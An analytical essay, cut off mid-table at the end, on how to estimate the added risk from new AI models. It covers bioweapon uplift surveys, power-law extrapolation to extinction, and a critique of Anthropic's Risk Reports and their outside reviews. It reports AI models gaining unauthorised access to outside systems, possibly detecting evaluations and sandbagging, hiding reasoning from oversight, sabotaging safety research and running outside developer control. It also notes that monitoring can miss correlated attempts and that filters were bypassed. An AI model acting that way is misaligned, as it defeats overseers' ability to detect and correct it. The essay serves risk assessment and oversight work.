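The increments below are in percentage points. The last two cover the whole period to 2030, so dividing them by four or five makes them comparable with the yearly figures above them. The figures from Righetti, the dashboard and the surveys are medians, while Greenblatt's is one person's rough guess.

| Estimate | Event | Baseline | Condition | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
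| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 survey | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% a year | AI matches top virologists on a written test | 1.2 a year |
| Same survey | Same | 0.3% a year | Half of non-experts can make influenza | 0.95 a year, or 0.1 with safeguards and DNA screening |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% a year | 25% of novices with models complete the core tasks, against 5% without | 0.4 a year |
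| Righetti | Epidemic started by an individual or very small group, at least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% a year | AI helps with both laboratory work and planning | About 0.9 a year (12,000 expected deaths) |
| Greenblatt | Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | Similar models exist, but only behind good safeguards | Open-weight models significantly help amateurs | Somewhat more than 0.1 a year (100,000 expected deaths) |
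| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 expert panel | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 0.08% by 2030, with slow progress | Rapid progress | 0.92 by 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI forecasters | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | 0.47% by 2030 | Frontier models improve somewhat faster than expected | About 0.2 by 2030 |

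## How small is the increment for an event that could end humanity?

Most published increments for biological attacks concern epidemics that kill between 100,000 and a few tens of millions of people. An epidemic that killed all 8 billion people would be 80,000 times as deadly as one that killed 100,000. A model that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of the smaller event adds far less to the chance of the larger one. How much less depends on how quickly epidemics become rarer as the death toll rises.

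### From 100,000 deaths to 8 billion

Death tolls in wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, which means that the chance of at least *x* deaths falls as a power of *x*:

P(deaths ≥ *x*) = *C* × *x*^−α

*C* is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. An event with ten times as many deaths is ten times less likely if α is 1, but only about 3.2 times less likely if α is 0.5.

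In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie use an exponent of 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons and 0.41 for wars. With an exponent of 0.5, an event with 8 billion deaths is about 280 times less likely than one with 100,000, because 280 is roughly the square root of 80,000, the ratio of the two death tolls. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolate only to 5 billion deaths, then assume that one in ten events of that size would lead to extinction, for instance because society breaks down. The table applies several such assumptions to an increment of one percentage point a year.

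| Assumption | Divide the increment by | Added chance of extinction a year | Expected deaths a year from extinction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.41 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 780,000 |
| Exponent 0.5 | 280 | 1 in 28,000 | 280,000 |
| Exponent 0.5 up to 5 billion deaths, then one in ten | 2,200 | 1 in 220,000 | 36,000 |
| Exponent 1 | 80,000 | 1 in 8 million | 1,000 |

When the exponent is below 1, deaths rise faster than probability falls, so the rarest events account for most of the expected deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie see this pattern in the records, where the attacks of September 11, 2001 caused the vast majority of American deaths from terrorism.

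But those attacks killed about 3,000 people, and extinction would kill about 8 billion, more than two million times as many. There are no data on terrorism between those two death tolls, so the estimate depends on which curve is used. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend a power law for wars and get a 1 in 2 million chance per year of extinction from biological warfare. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits other curves to get its "astronomically low" chance.

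### What the curve leaves out

A power law has no upper limit. With an exponent of 0.5, it implies that an epidemic that killed 80 billion people would be only about three times less likely than one that killed 8 billion, even though there are not 80 billion people. The real curve must therefore drop steeply somewhere before the death toll reaches the whole population.

The increment probably drops well before the death toll reaches all of humanity. A disease that caused extinction would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and defeat every attempt to detect and treat it. Any survivors would also have to be unable to support themselves or have children, as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention only one mammal species that disease has wiped out, a rat on Christmas Island.

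A deliberately designed disease could make extinction more likely than the curve implies. Evolution often forces a trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how well it spreads, which a designer might try to avoid. Past attacks provide no evidence about whether they could. Disease has nearly wiped out single populations before. The Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population after European diseases arrived, though such collapses were worst where several diseases struck at once and people had no immunity.

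A new model may also raise some parts of the curve more than others. One that helps novices copy a known virus adds epidemics about as deadly as that virus, so it may add almost nothing to the chance of extinction. In Righetti's main calculation, the upper end of the interval for the average death toll was 10 million. A model that helped experts design new diseases might hardly change the number of epidemics but make the worst ones more likely. The Active Site trial measured help with established laboratory methods, so its result is mainly evidence about the first kind of model.

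### Extinction baselines

Humans have existed long enough to set a useful limit on the yearly rate of extinction from natural causes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bases this limit on the fact that modern humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). A species would have only a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and about a one-in-a-million chance at 1 in 14,000.

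Only survivors can make this calculation, so they would find a long record of survival even if the danger had been high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several versions of this bias. Correcting for the simplest changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if humans needed a nearly fixed period of about 200,000 years before they could do science, which the researchers consider implausible. However, their limits cover only dangers that early humans also faced, and the researchers offer no similar guarantee for biological weapons.

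Analysts have relied on surveys and rough models to estimate the risk from engineered diseases. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 89 superforecasters and 80 experts exchanged arguments about threats to humanity and revised their forecasts. Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the forecasts on disease. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance that an engineered disease would cause extinction by 2100, and the median biorisk expert gave a 1% chance.

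The yearly figures below spread each estimate evenly over its period.

| Source | Cause of extinction | Chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | All natural causes | Probably below 1 in 87,000 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Natural disease | 1 in 4.3 million |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Engineered disease | 1 in 780,000 |
| Tournament, biorisk experts | Engineered disease | 1 in 7,800 |
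| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, power law | Biological terrorism | 1 in 710,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, research risks | Accident with or misuse of a modified virus | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
| Survey at a 2008 Oxford conference | Engineered disease | 1 in 4,600 |
| Toby Ord (existential catastrophe) | Engineered disease | 1 in 3,000 |

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey expected AI to make epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths five times as likely. If AI raised the risk of an extinction-level disease by the same factor, the increment would be four times the baseline. That is about 1 in 195,000 a year, or 41,000 expected deaths, from the superforecasters' baseline, and about 1 in 1,950, or 4.1 million, from the experts'. Both increments are probably too high, because the baseline forecasts run to 2100 and so already include some of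 the AI that the participants expected.

The two groups disagreed most about the last step, from killing a tenth of humanity to extinction. Superforecasters gave an engineered disease a 0.8% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity, 80 times their figure for extinction. The experts gave it a 3% chance, only three times their own extinction figure. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 would also give a factor of about three, so it fits the experts' answers. The superforecasters evidently expected many people to survive even a very bad pandemic.

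There are good reasons to give the experts' 1% little weight. Only seven of them answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly among people who study existential risk. *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* dismisses the result for these reasons and because the experts had not finished their education. The last reason is overstated. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students, but the group also included a professor and medical doctors.

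The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile with one another. Their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes, or that the experts had other causes in mind, such as an AI releasing a disease itself.

### Thorstad's objections

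The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that even the middle of this range lacks support. In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), he argues that a probability can as easily be one in ten billion as one in a hundred, so a claim like Ord's, of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe over a century, needs a detailed argument. He finds that Ord mostly describes how people could cause a pandemic like the one in 1918, and says nobody thinks such a pandemic has a 1 in 30 chance of ending civilisation for good.

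Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the lower estimates. To calculate the risk from research on modified viruses, Millett and Snyder-Beattie start from a risk assessment for the US government, which put the yearly chance of an accident in the United States causing a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They multiply this by eight to include deliberate misuse and research in other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". The government assessment modelled nothing worse than 80 million deaths. Their power law for terrorism also has a weakness, because it assumes one attack a year and treats every attack as killing at least one person, although most of the recorded incidents killed nobody.

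Thorstad argued in his post that 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 would not produce one existential catastrophe. One reader objected that the repetitions should be of natural pandemics in general, because some might kill most of the people they infect. The same reader also pointed out that Ord's estimate runs to the end of the century, and that nobody today can have empirical evidence about what amateurs will be able to do with the biology of 2085. Another reader replied that trends in laboratory accidents would still be some evidence, and that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too.

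Millett and Snyder-Beattie likewise call their figures conservative because history does not include a technology that would let many more people build advanced weapons. That is a fair reason to think the risk could exceed the historical trend, but it isn't enough to estimate by how much. Thorstad's objection works well against Ord's figure, which is about 240 times the power-law estimate for terrorism. It is weaker against a figure near one in a million a year, because a critic who thinks the true figure is one in ten billion also has to justify that estimate.

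The disagreement affects what governments should spend. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction by 1%. They find that if future generations count for little, the programme is good value only when the risk is above roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. In the table, only the estimates from the tournament's experts, the 2008 survey and Ord reach that level. If future people count fully, even the low estimates justify the programme, because a population of 10 billion lasting another 1.6 million years would have 16 quadrillion years of life in total. Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such calculations ignore the other dangers humanity would still face afterwards.

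### A small risk per model and a large total

Estimates for AI itself are much higher. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Julian Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%. The models' answers don't independently confirm the researchers' estimates, because the models had probably learned from published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasts.

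The researchers' question covered all future advances in AI and set no deadline. Someone can therefore answer 5% and still believe that today's models are almost harmless. Suppose ten generations of models share a total risk of 5%, and each generation carries twice the risk of the one before. If the first generation's share is *r*, the total is

*r* + 2*r* + 4*r* + … + 512*r* = 1,023*r*

so the first generation carries about 0.005% and the tenth 2.5%. The table compares this with two other patterns.

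| Risk per generation | First | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Doubles | 0.005% | 0.08% | 2.5% |
| Triples | 0.0002% | 0.014% | 3.3% |

If several developers release models in the same generation, each model's share is smaller. But 0.005% is not negligible, because if losing control killed everyone, a 0.005% chance of that would amount to about 390,000 expected deaths.

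This arithmetic can't show which generation the current models belong to. If the risk doubles each time and today's models are the eighth generation of ten, they account for 0.6 of the five percentage points, more than a hundred times the first generation's share. A good safety record can't show it either, because the first five generations together account for only 0.15 points and would very probably be harmless whether or not the later ones were dangerous. Tests of whether a model could evade control, and whether it would try, are better evidence than the number of uneventful releases.

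### Having a model and training a stronger one

Dividing the total risk among generations treats each model's risk as a single quantity. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in separating two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in the world, and it accumulates each month the model is in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far ability advances, not on how long that takes.

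In an invented example, training a model carries a one-off risk of 0.10%, and using it carries a risk of 0.01% a month. The model contributes about 0.16% in total if its developer replaces it after six months, and about 0.34% if people use it for two years. Some of that risk would have existed anyway if an older model had stayed in use. If the older model's risk was 0.006% a month, the new one adds only 0.004 percentage points for each month it replaces the older one, plus the risk from training.

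The split between step hazard and state hazard affects which precautions help. A developer that tests a finished model and decides against releasing it avoids much of the state hazard, but it has already taken whatever risk came from training. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't end the state hazard by withdrawing it. According to Gan, slower development leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard unless researchers use the time to make models safer. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but models already in use remain a risk.

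Gan applies the distinction to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario covers the 18 months from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. In the group's worked example, the chance of permanently losing control during this period is 75% at full speed. That corresponds to an average hazard of 7.7% a month, but the hazard varies greatly over the period. Without any new safety knowledge, the final model's monthly hazard would be about 57 times a ceiling of close to 1%. Someone who accepts the 75% estimate could therefore assign very little risk to a model released before the period began.

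These numbers are the group's judgements, not measurements. The AI Futures Project has also suggested limiting each company to a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. Enforcing this limit would require estimating the risk from one company's models, which is harder than surveying people about all future AI.

### How a harmless model can change later risk

A model that could not itself end humanity may still make later models more or less dangerous. If it speeds up AI research, stronger systems arrive sooner and researchers have less time to learn how to control them. If it helps with safety research, researchers learn more in the time they have.

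In Gan's scenario, a lab that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the hazard of later models every 2.9 months. Losing one month of that work would leave the hazard about 27% higher. If the remaining risk was 5%, that would add roughly 1.35 percentage points, more than any of the increments for epidemics. Gaining a month would remove about 1.1 points.

The real effect of a month would probably be much smaller, because labs in the scenario normally devote only 5% of their computing power to safety. Gan also stresses that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. A model's indirect effect could therefore be far larger than its direct effect, or close to zero. Whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the model helps safety research more than it speeds up everything else.

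Ryan Greenblatt argues for tolerating some open-weight releases because of an indirect effect of this kind. He thinks they would help outside researchers and make the public more aware of what AI can do, which would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. He thinks this reduction probably outweighs the 100,000 deaths a year he expects the releases to cause.

By his estimates, the required reduction in risk is very small. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. Saving 100,000 expected lives would mean lowering that expected toll by one part in 16,000. If a year of open releases lowered the expected share of humanity killed from 20% to 19.998%, the benefit would outweigh the harm.

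A harm that small is as plausible as a benefit that small, and an increase of one part in 16,000 would double the total harm. Greenblatt acknowledges that open releases also help people outside the big companies make AI more capable, which he considers probably bad on balance. His conclusion therefore depends on his judgement that the benefits to safety exceed this harm, and no experiment has measured either.

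One reader questioned the benefits in 2025, replying that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly used smaller ones. If so, developers could release the small models, which become dangerous later, and keep the largest ones closed without much loss to research. Greenblatt answered that researchers do use models of intermediate size and would probably move to larger ones. He accepts that the benefits would be much lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models. This seems the strongest argument against the releases, since researchers could then get much of the benefit without terrorists getting the same models.

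The case also depends on how likely a takeover is. If the expected toll were 0.1% of humanity instead of 20%, the releases would have to reduce that toll by 1.25% to save 100,000 lives, which is much harder to assume. Greenblatt does not campaign for the releases, and he expects them to become harmful once models significantly speed up AI research or can survive and copy themselves without human help.

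Small disasters could also make an extinction-level one less likely by prompting governments to act early. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, that the first AI-assisted attack would probably kill very few people, and that governments would then restrict the models.

The essay acknowledges that attacks may be so rare, and progress so fast, that none happens in between. This is a serious problem, because the tally from 1972 to 2014 contains only one fatal attack. If that rate continued and AI took two years to go from doubling the effectiveness of attacks to multiplying it a thousandfold, there would be a 95% chance of no fatal attack in those two years. Astral Codex Ten predicts that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and argues that AI-assisted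 hacking would alarm governments anyway. But even a tenfold increase in frequency would leave a 62% chance of no fatal attack.

Astral Codex Ten does not expect a small disaster to come before a loss of control, because an AI capable of taking over would try to avoid alerting anyone until it was ready. Preparing a defence could take years of research. Astral Codex Ten is less concerned about losing control of open-weight models, because the best closed models have been about six months ahead of them. Developers who had learned to control the closed models would have that time to prepare for open ones of similar ability. This gives little reassurance about a new closed frontier model, because developers have no earlier model of similar ability to learn from.

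## How do developers argue that a new model's risk is still low?

A developer with no comparable earlier model has to base its argument on tests, safeguards and experience with weaker models. Anthropic makes this argument in a series of long reports, which began in February with its *Risk Report* (2026). The system card for each new model mainly covers what the model can do, while the Risk Reports also cover safeguards and rate the remaining risk in words. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, so its ratings generally concern events far worse than one with 100,000 deaths.

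### Splitting up the expected harm

The second report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), covers the models the company had by July 15. The most capable were Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses only internally. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic considers the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including sabotage of safety research, flaws planted to help future models, and interference in government decisions.

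Most of this harm would be indirect. In February, Anthropic gave the example of sabotage that makes a global catastrophe 50% more likely, and counted its expected harm as half that of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe had a 4% chance of happening (an invented figure), the sabotage would add two percentage points.

Anthropic defines the total risk as the expected catastrophic harm that misaligned models would cause and safeguards would fail to prevent. It splits this total by kind of misalignment. Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it exists, and "unknown" otherwise. It is "pervasive" if it would appear in a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in particular ones. For each kind,

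expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × share of that harm left unmitigated

Anthropic puts words, not numbers, into this formula:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would do | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with chance | Low |

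Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, so the chance of known misalignment is high. The company still considers the expected harm low because, in the cases it has seen, the models seemed to be trying to complete their assigned tasks rather than pursue a larger aim of their own.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that the formula is true by definition. It would also hold for a very dangerous model, so the argument depends entirely on the evidence for each rating.

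The formula also leaves out two kinds of harm, whose risk Anthropic rates separately as low. The first is harm that arises in some way not on the list of eight. Anthropic considers this unlikely mainly because its staff thought carefully about what could go wrong. Mowshowitz replies that good defences against the eight expected threats are little evidence of safety from an unexpected one, because the company designed them for those eight. The second is harm from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose. Anthropic thinks this would be hard to do undetected and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. But Mowshowitz notes that a person could plant a flaw for some limited purpose and cause far more damage than they intended.

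### How much depends on models being unable to act covertly

Anthropic first claims that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to assess them and limit harm. Most of its other claims depend on this one because they rely on nobody having seen signs of severe misalignment, which is reassuring only if those signs would have been visible.

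An example with invented figures shows how much the claim matters. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 2% chance that a model has severe and pervasive misalignment, and that oversight would reveal it 95% of the time. If nothing turns up, the chance falls to

(2% × 5%) / (98% + 2% × 5%) ≈ 0.1%

Suppose also that such a model would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time if nobody intervened, and that safeguards would fail to prevent 30% of the harm. The risk is then 0.1% × 10% × 30%, or 0.003%.

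If the model can act covertly, oversight might reveal the misalignment only 10% of the time. Finding nothing would then lower the chance of misalignment only from 2% to 1.8%. Safeguards would also work less well, perhaps leaving 90% of the harm unmitigated. The risk would then be 0.16%, more than fifty times as high as before. Wrongly assuming that the model cannot act covertly therefore affects two of the three factors, even though they look independent in the formula.

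Anthropic's evidence for the claim is that its models do badly in tests of whether they can hide their reasoning and actions. But a model with strong covert abilities might recognise the test and hide those abilities. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges models may notice evaluations more consistently than researchers believe and may deliberately underperform in them. Anthropic also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The February report already depended in this way on the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not undermine the company's assessment of its alignment.

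Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would need many attempts to do serious harm and that its staff would notice at least one of them. With ten attempts, each with an independent 20% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. But if all ten fell into the same gap in monitoring, they would not be independent, and the chance could be close to zero. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic said in an October filing for its stock market listing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

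The argument from repeated attempts does not work for harm that is hard to reverse, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control, because a single success might be enough to cause it. Anthropic believes it would probably still limit the damage. Mowshowitz finds this part of Anthropic's case unconvincing.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment at least six times since its pilot report of October 2025:

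| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

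Anthropic gave the April rating in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), where it also said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In August it raised the rating, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Two weeks earlier it had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, and it later found a fourth, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

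Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain of its arguments, not because it had calculated that some factor had grown. It thought the arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating was a reasonable response to surprising incidents, but the change does not measure how much more dangerous Mythos 5 is than Opus 4.6.

The suggestion that the overall risk might still be "very low" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts. Mowshowitz makes this point and would have called the overall risk "medium".

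A developer can change a model's risk rating months after release. In its August report, Anthropic raised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed in that report that some contractors' conversations had bypassed its biological filters for eleven months, as The Next Web reported. The February models had not changed, but Anthropic had learned more about its safeguards.

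### Thresholds for weapons

Developers also set capability thresholds based on what a model could do without safeguards. A model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards, but the remaining risk may be low if they work.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, where the main concern is individuals or small groups with few resources. CB-2 covers help with new weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19 and would probably take an expert team to build. In August, Anthropic narrowed the second threshold so that it now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz considers that a sensible main test but worries that a model could contribute to a new weapon in some other way.

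In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the model at CB-1 but below CB-2. It differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, citing the model's poor strategic judgement among other things.

The company did so again for Mythos 5.2 in November, as Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used the model on difficult but harmless research problems, including one on viruses that infect only bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or which details were important. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would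 have changed it. Unless the company sets that score in advance, it can always explain why the latest increase was not enough.

For new weapons, Anthropic also gives rough odds, which Mowshowitz quotes. It estimates a 1–10% chance that any one group makes a serious attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that a finished weapon is used or escapes. Multiplying these gives odds of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. For the total risk per decade, Anthropic treats 1 in 50, or about 0.2% a year, as the high end and mentions estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. These totals match the per-group odds if about ten groups could try.

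In February, Anthropic rated this risk "low", with substantial uncertainty. If the weapon killed ten times as many people as COVID-19, or about 210 million, the range would mean roughly 1,000 to 420,000 expected deaths a year. These figures cover the whole threat, not just the part that AI adds. Mowshowitz thinks even the high end is too low, because governments would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed, and because dangerous germs have escaped by accident before.

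### A threshold for automated research

Anthropic also has a threshold for faster AI research, which would leave less time to make later models safe. A model crosses this threshold if it could fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers, or if AI has doubled the pace of progress from what it was before AI contributed. Anthropic regards the doubling as an early warning. It most fears a feedback loop that produces an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year.

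Anthropic tests how close models are to replacing its researchers by having them look for the causes of problems its staff have already solved. Mythos 5 found the cause of 50.3% of the problems and Model 2 found the cause of 62.8%. The company thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. It rated the risk from automated research as "low" in August, up from "very low" in February. It said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

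The second condition has been harder to apply. In September, Anthropic said that its measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace with Opus 5.5. In November, its central estimate for Mythos 5.2 was 1.88 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When it refitted the statistical model 100 times, 32 of the estimates were 2 or higher. Anthropic concluded in the system card that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

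A day after the release, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models. Its policy allows this, since the threshold applies when the company can "observe or expect" such a speed-up. Mowshowitz argues that Mythos 5.2 should have counted as meeting the threshold by itself, because an interval that extends to 2.28 doesn't rule out a doubling. Anthropic's first conclusion was reasonable if a model crosses the threshold only when the evidence shows a doubling, but wrong if the developer has to show that no doubling has occurred.

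OpenAI reversed the burden of proof in August, when it slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported. In September it placed Astra at its Critical level. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. Google DeepMind sets a lower alert threshold for each of its "critical capability levels" so that it can respond before a model reaches that level. None of these levels has a probability attached, so a model's move from High to Critical doesn't show how often anyone would use it to cause the new kind of harm.

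### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In March, METR (2026) published its review of the misalignment assessment for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had shared with it unredacted. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research. METR also saw an internal review, some of Anthropic's monitoring results, questions from a staff survey, and five passages missing from the public version.

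The reviewers had much less information for the misalignment part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

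METR had far better access, including extensive data that Anthropic had not published, for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. It also estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three times, though that estimate concerned a newer internal model.

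The two November findings are compatible, because the early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But they still matter for Anthropic's credibility, because if the July models had crossed the threshold, the company missed its own warning for months in the area where it had the most data.

METR has also compared Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part in a pilot assessment that URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026) summarises. METR analysed 44 incidents of misalignment and concluded that the AI agents of February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running outside their developer's control on a small scale. It did not think they could make such an operation robust. The assessment left out indirect harm, such as sabotage of safety research, so it offers little support for Anthropic's argument about the indirect harms it lists.

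All this access depends on the company's consent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, has the authority to request an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the report that month. Anthropic included a review by Claude. Such a review may catch errors of reasoning, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude models can deceive their overseers.

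Agreement on a rating is also worth less when nobody has defined it. Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium" for misalignment risk in August, then tentatively accepted "low" for a more capable model in November. He may have changed his mind about the evidence or used the words differently.

### Comparing a model with the one before it

Anthropic says it assesses both marginal and absolute risk, but it defines these terms in its own way. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Neither measures how much a new Claude model adds to the risk from the previous one.

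Anthropic comes closest to that comparison in the system card for Mythos 5.2, where it lists what has changed since the August report. The model has stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors, but Anthropic does not think they are strong enough to overturn the first claim. Improved capabilities also weaken Anthropic's argument that its tests would reveal misalignment. The company still rates the risk "low" because it believes its other evidence is sufficient. Mowshowitz likes the format but fears that Anthropic will dismiss one small change after another while the original argument gradually fails.

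Developers measure how much more capable each new model is, but the size of the gain can depend on the measure. Model 2 scored 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on the test that uses Anthropic's own research problems, closing more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and 85%. On the company's index of general ability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. The first result may be more relevant to the risk from automated research, but neither shows how much more likely a catastrophe has become.

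Suppose, with invented figures, that "very low" means a yearly risk below 0.01% and "low" means 0.01% to 0.1%. A new model could raise the risk from 0.02% to 0.08%, adding 0.06 percentage points, and the rating would stay "low". An increase from 0.009% to 0.011% would change the rating from "very low" to "low" despite adding only 0.002 points. Anthropic already gives a range for new biological weapons and a confidence interval for the pace of research. A range for misalignment would rest on much weaker evidence, but if Anthropic estimated it the same way for each model, readers could at least see whether it believed the latest model added closer to 0.002 points or 0.06.

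## How far can an estimate near zero be trusted?

Even if Anthropic published a numerical range, it would be only as reliable as the argument behind it. When the estimated risk is close to zero, the chance that the argument is wrong can matter more than the estimate itself.

### Adding the risk of a mistake

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for such mistakes. Their test case was the safety of particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. If a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's reasoning is sound. The whole risk is

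P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed. P(X | ¬A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer estimates a risk at one in a million. Suppose also that the argument behind the estimate has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000, to the risk. The total is about a hundred times the developer's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possible flaw.

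With the same chance of a flaw and the same risk if there is one, larger estimates hardly change:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Total risk | Increase |
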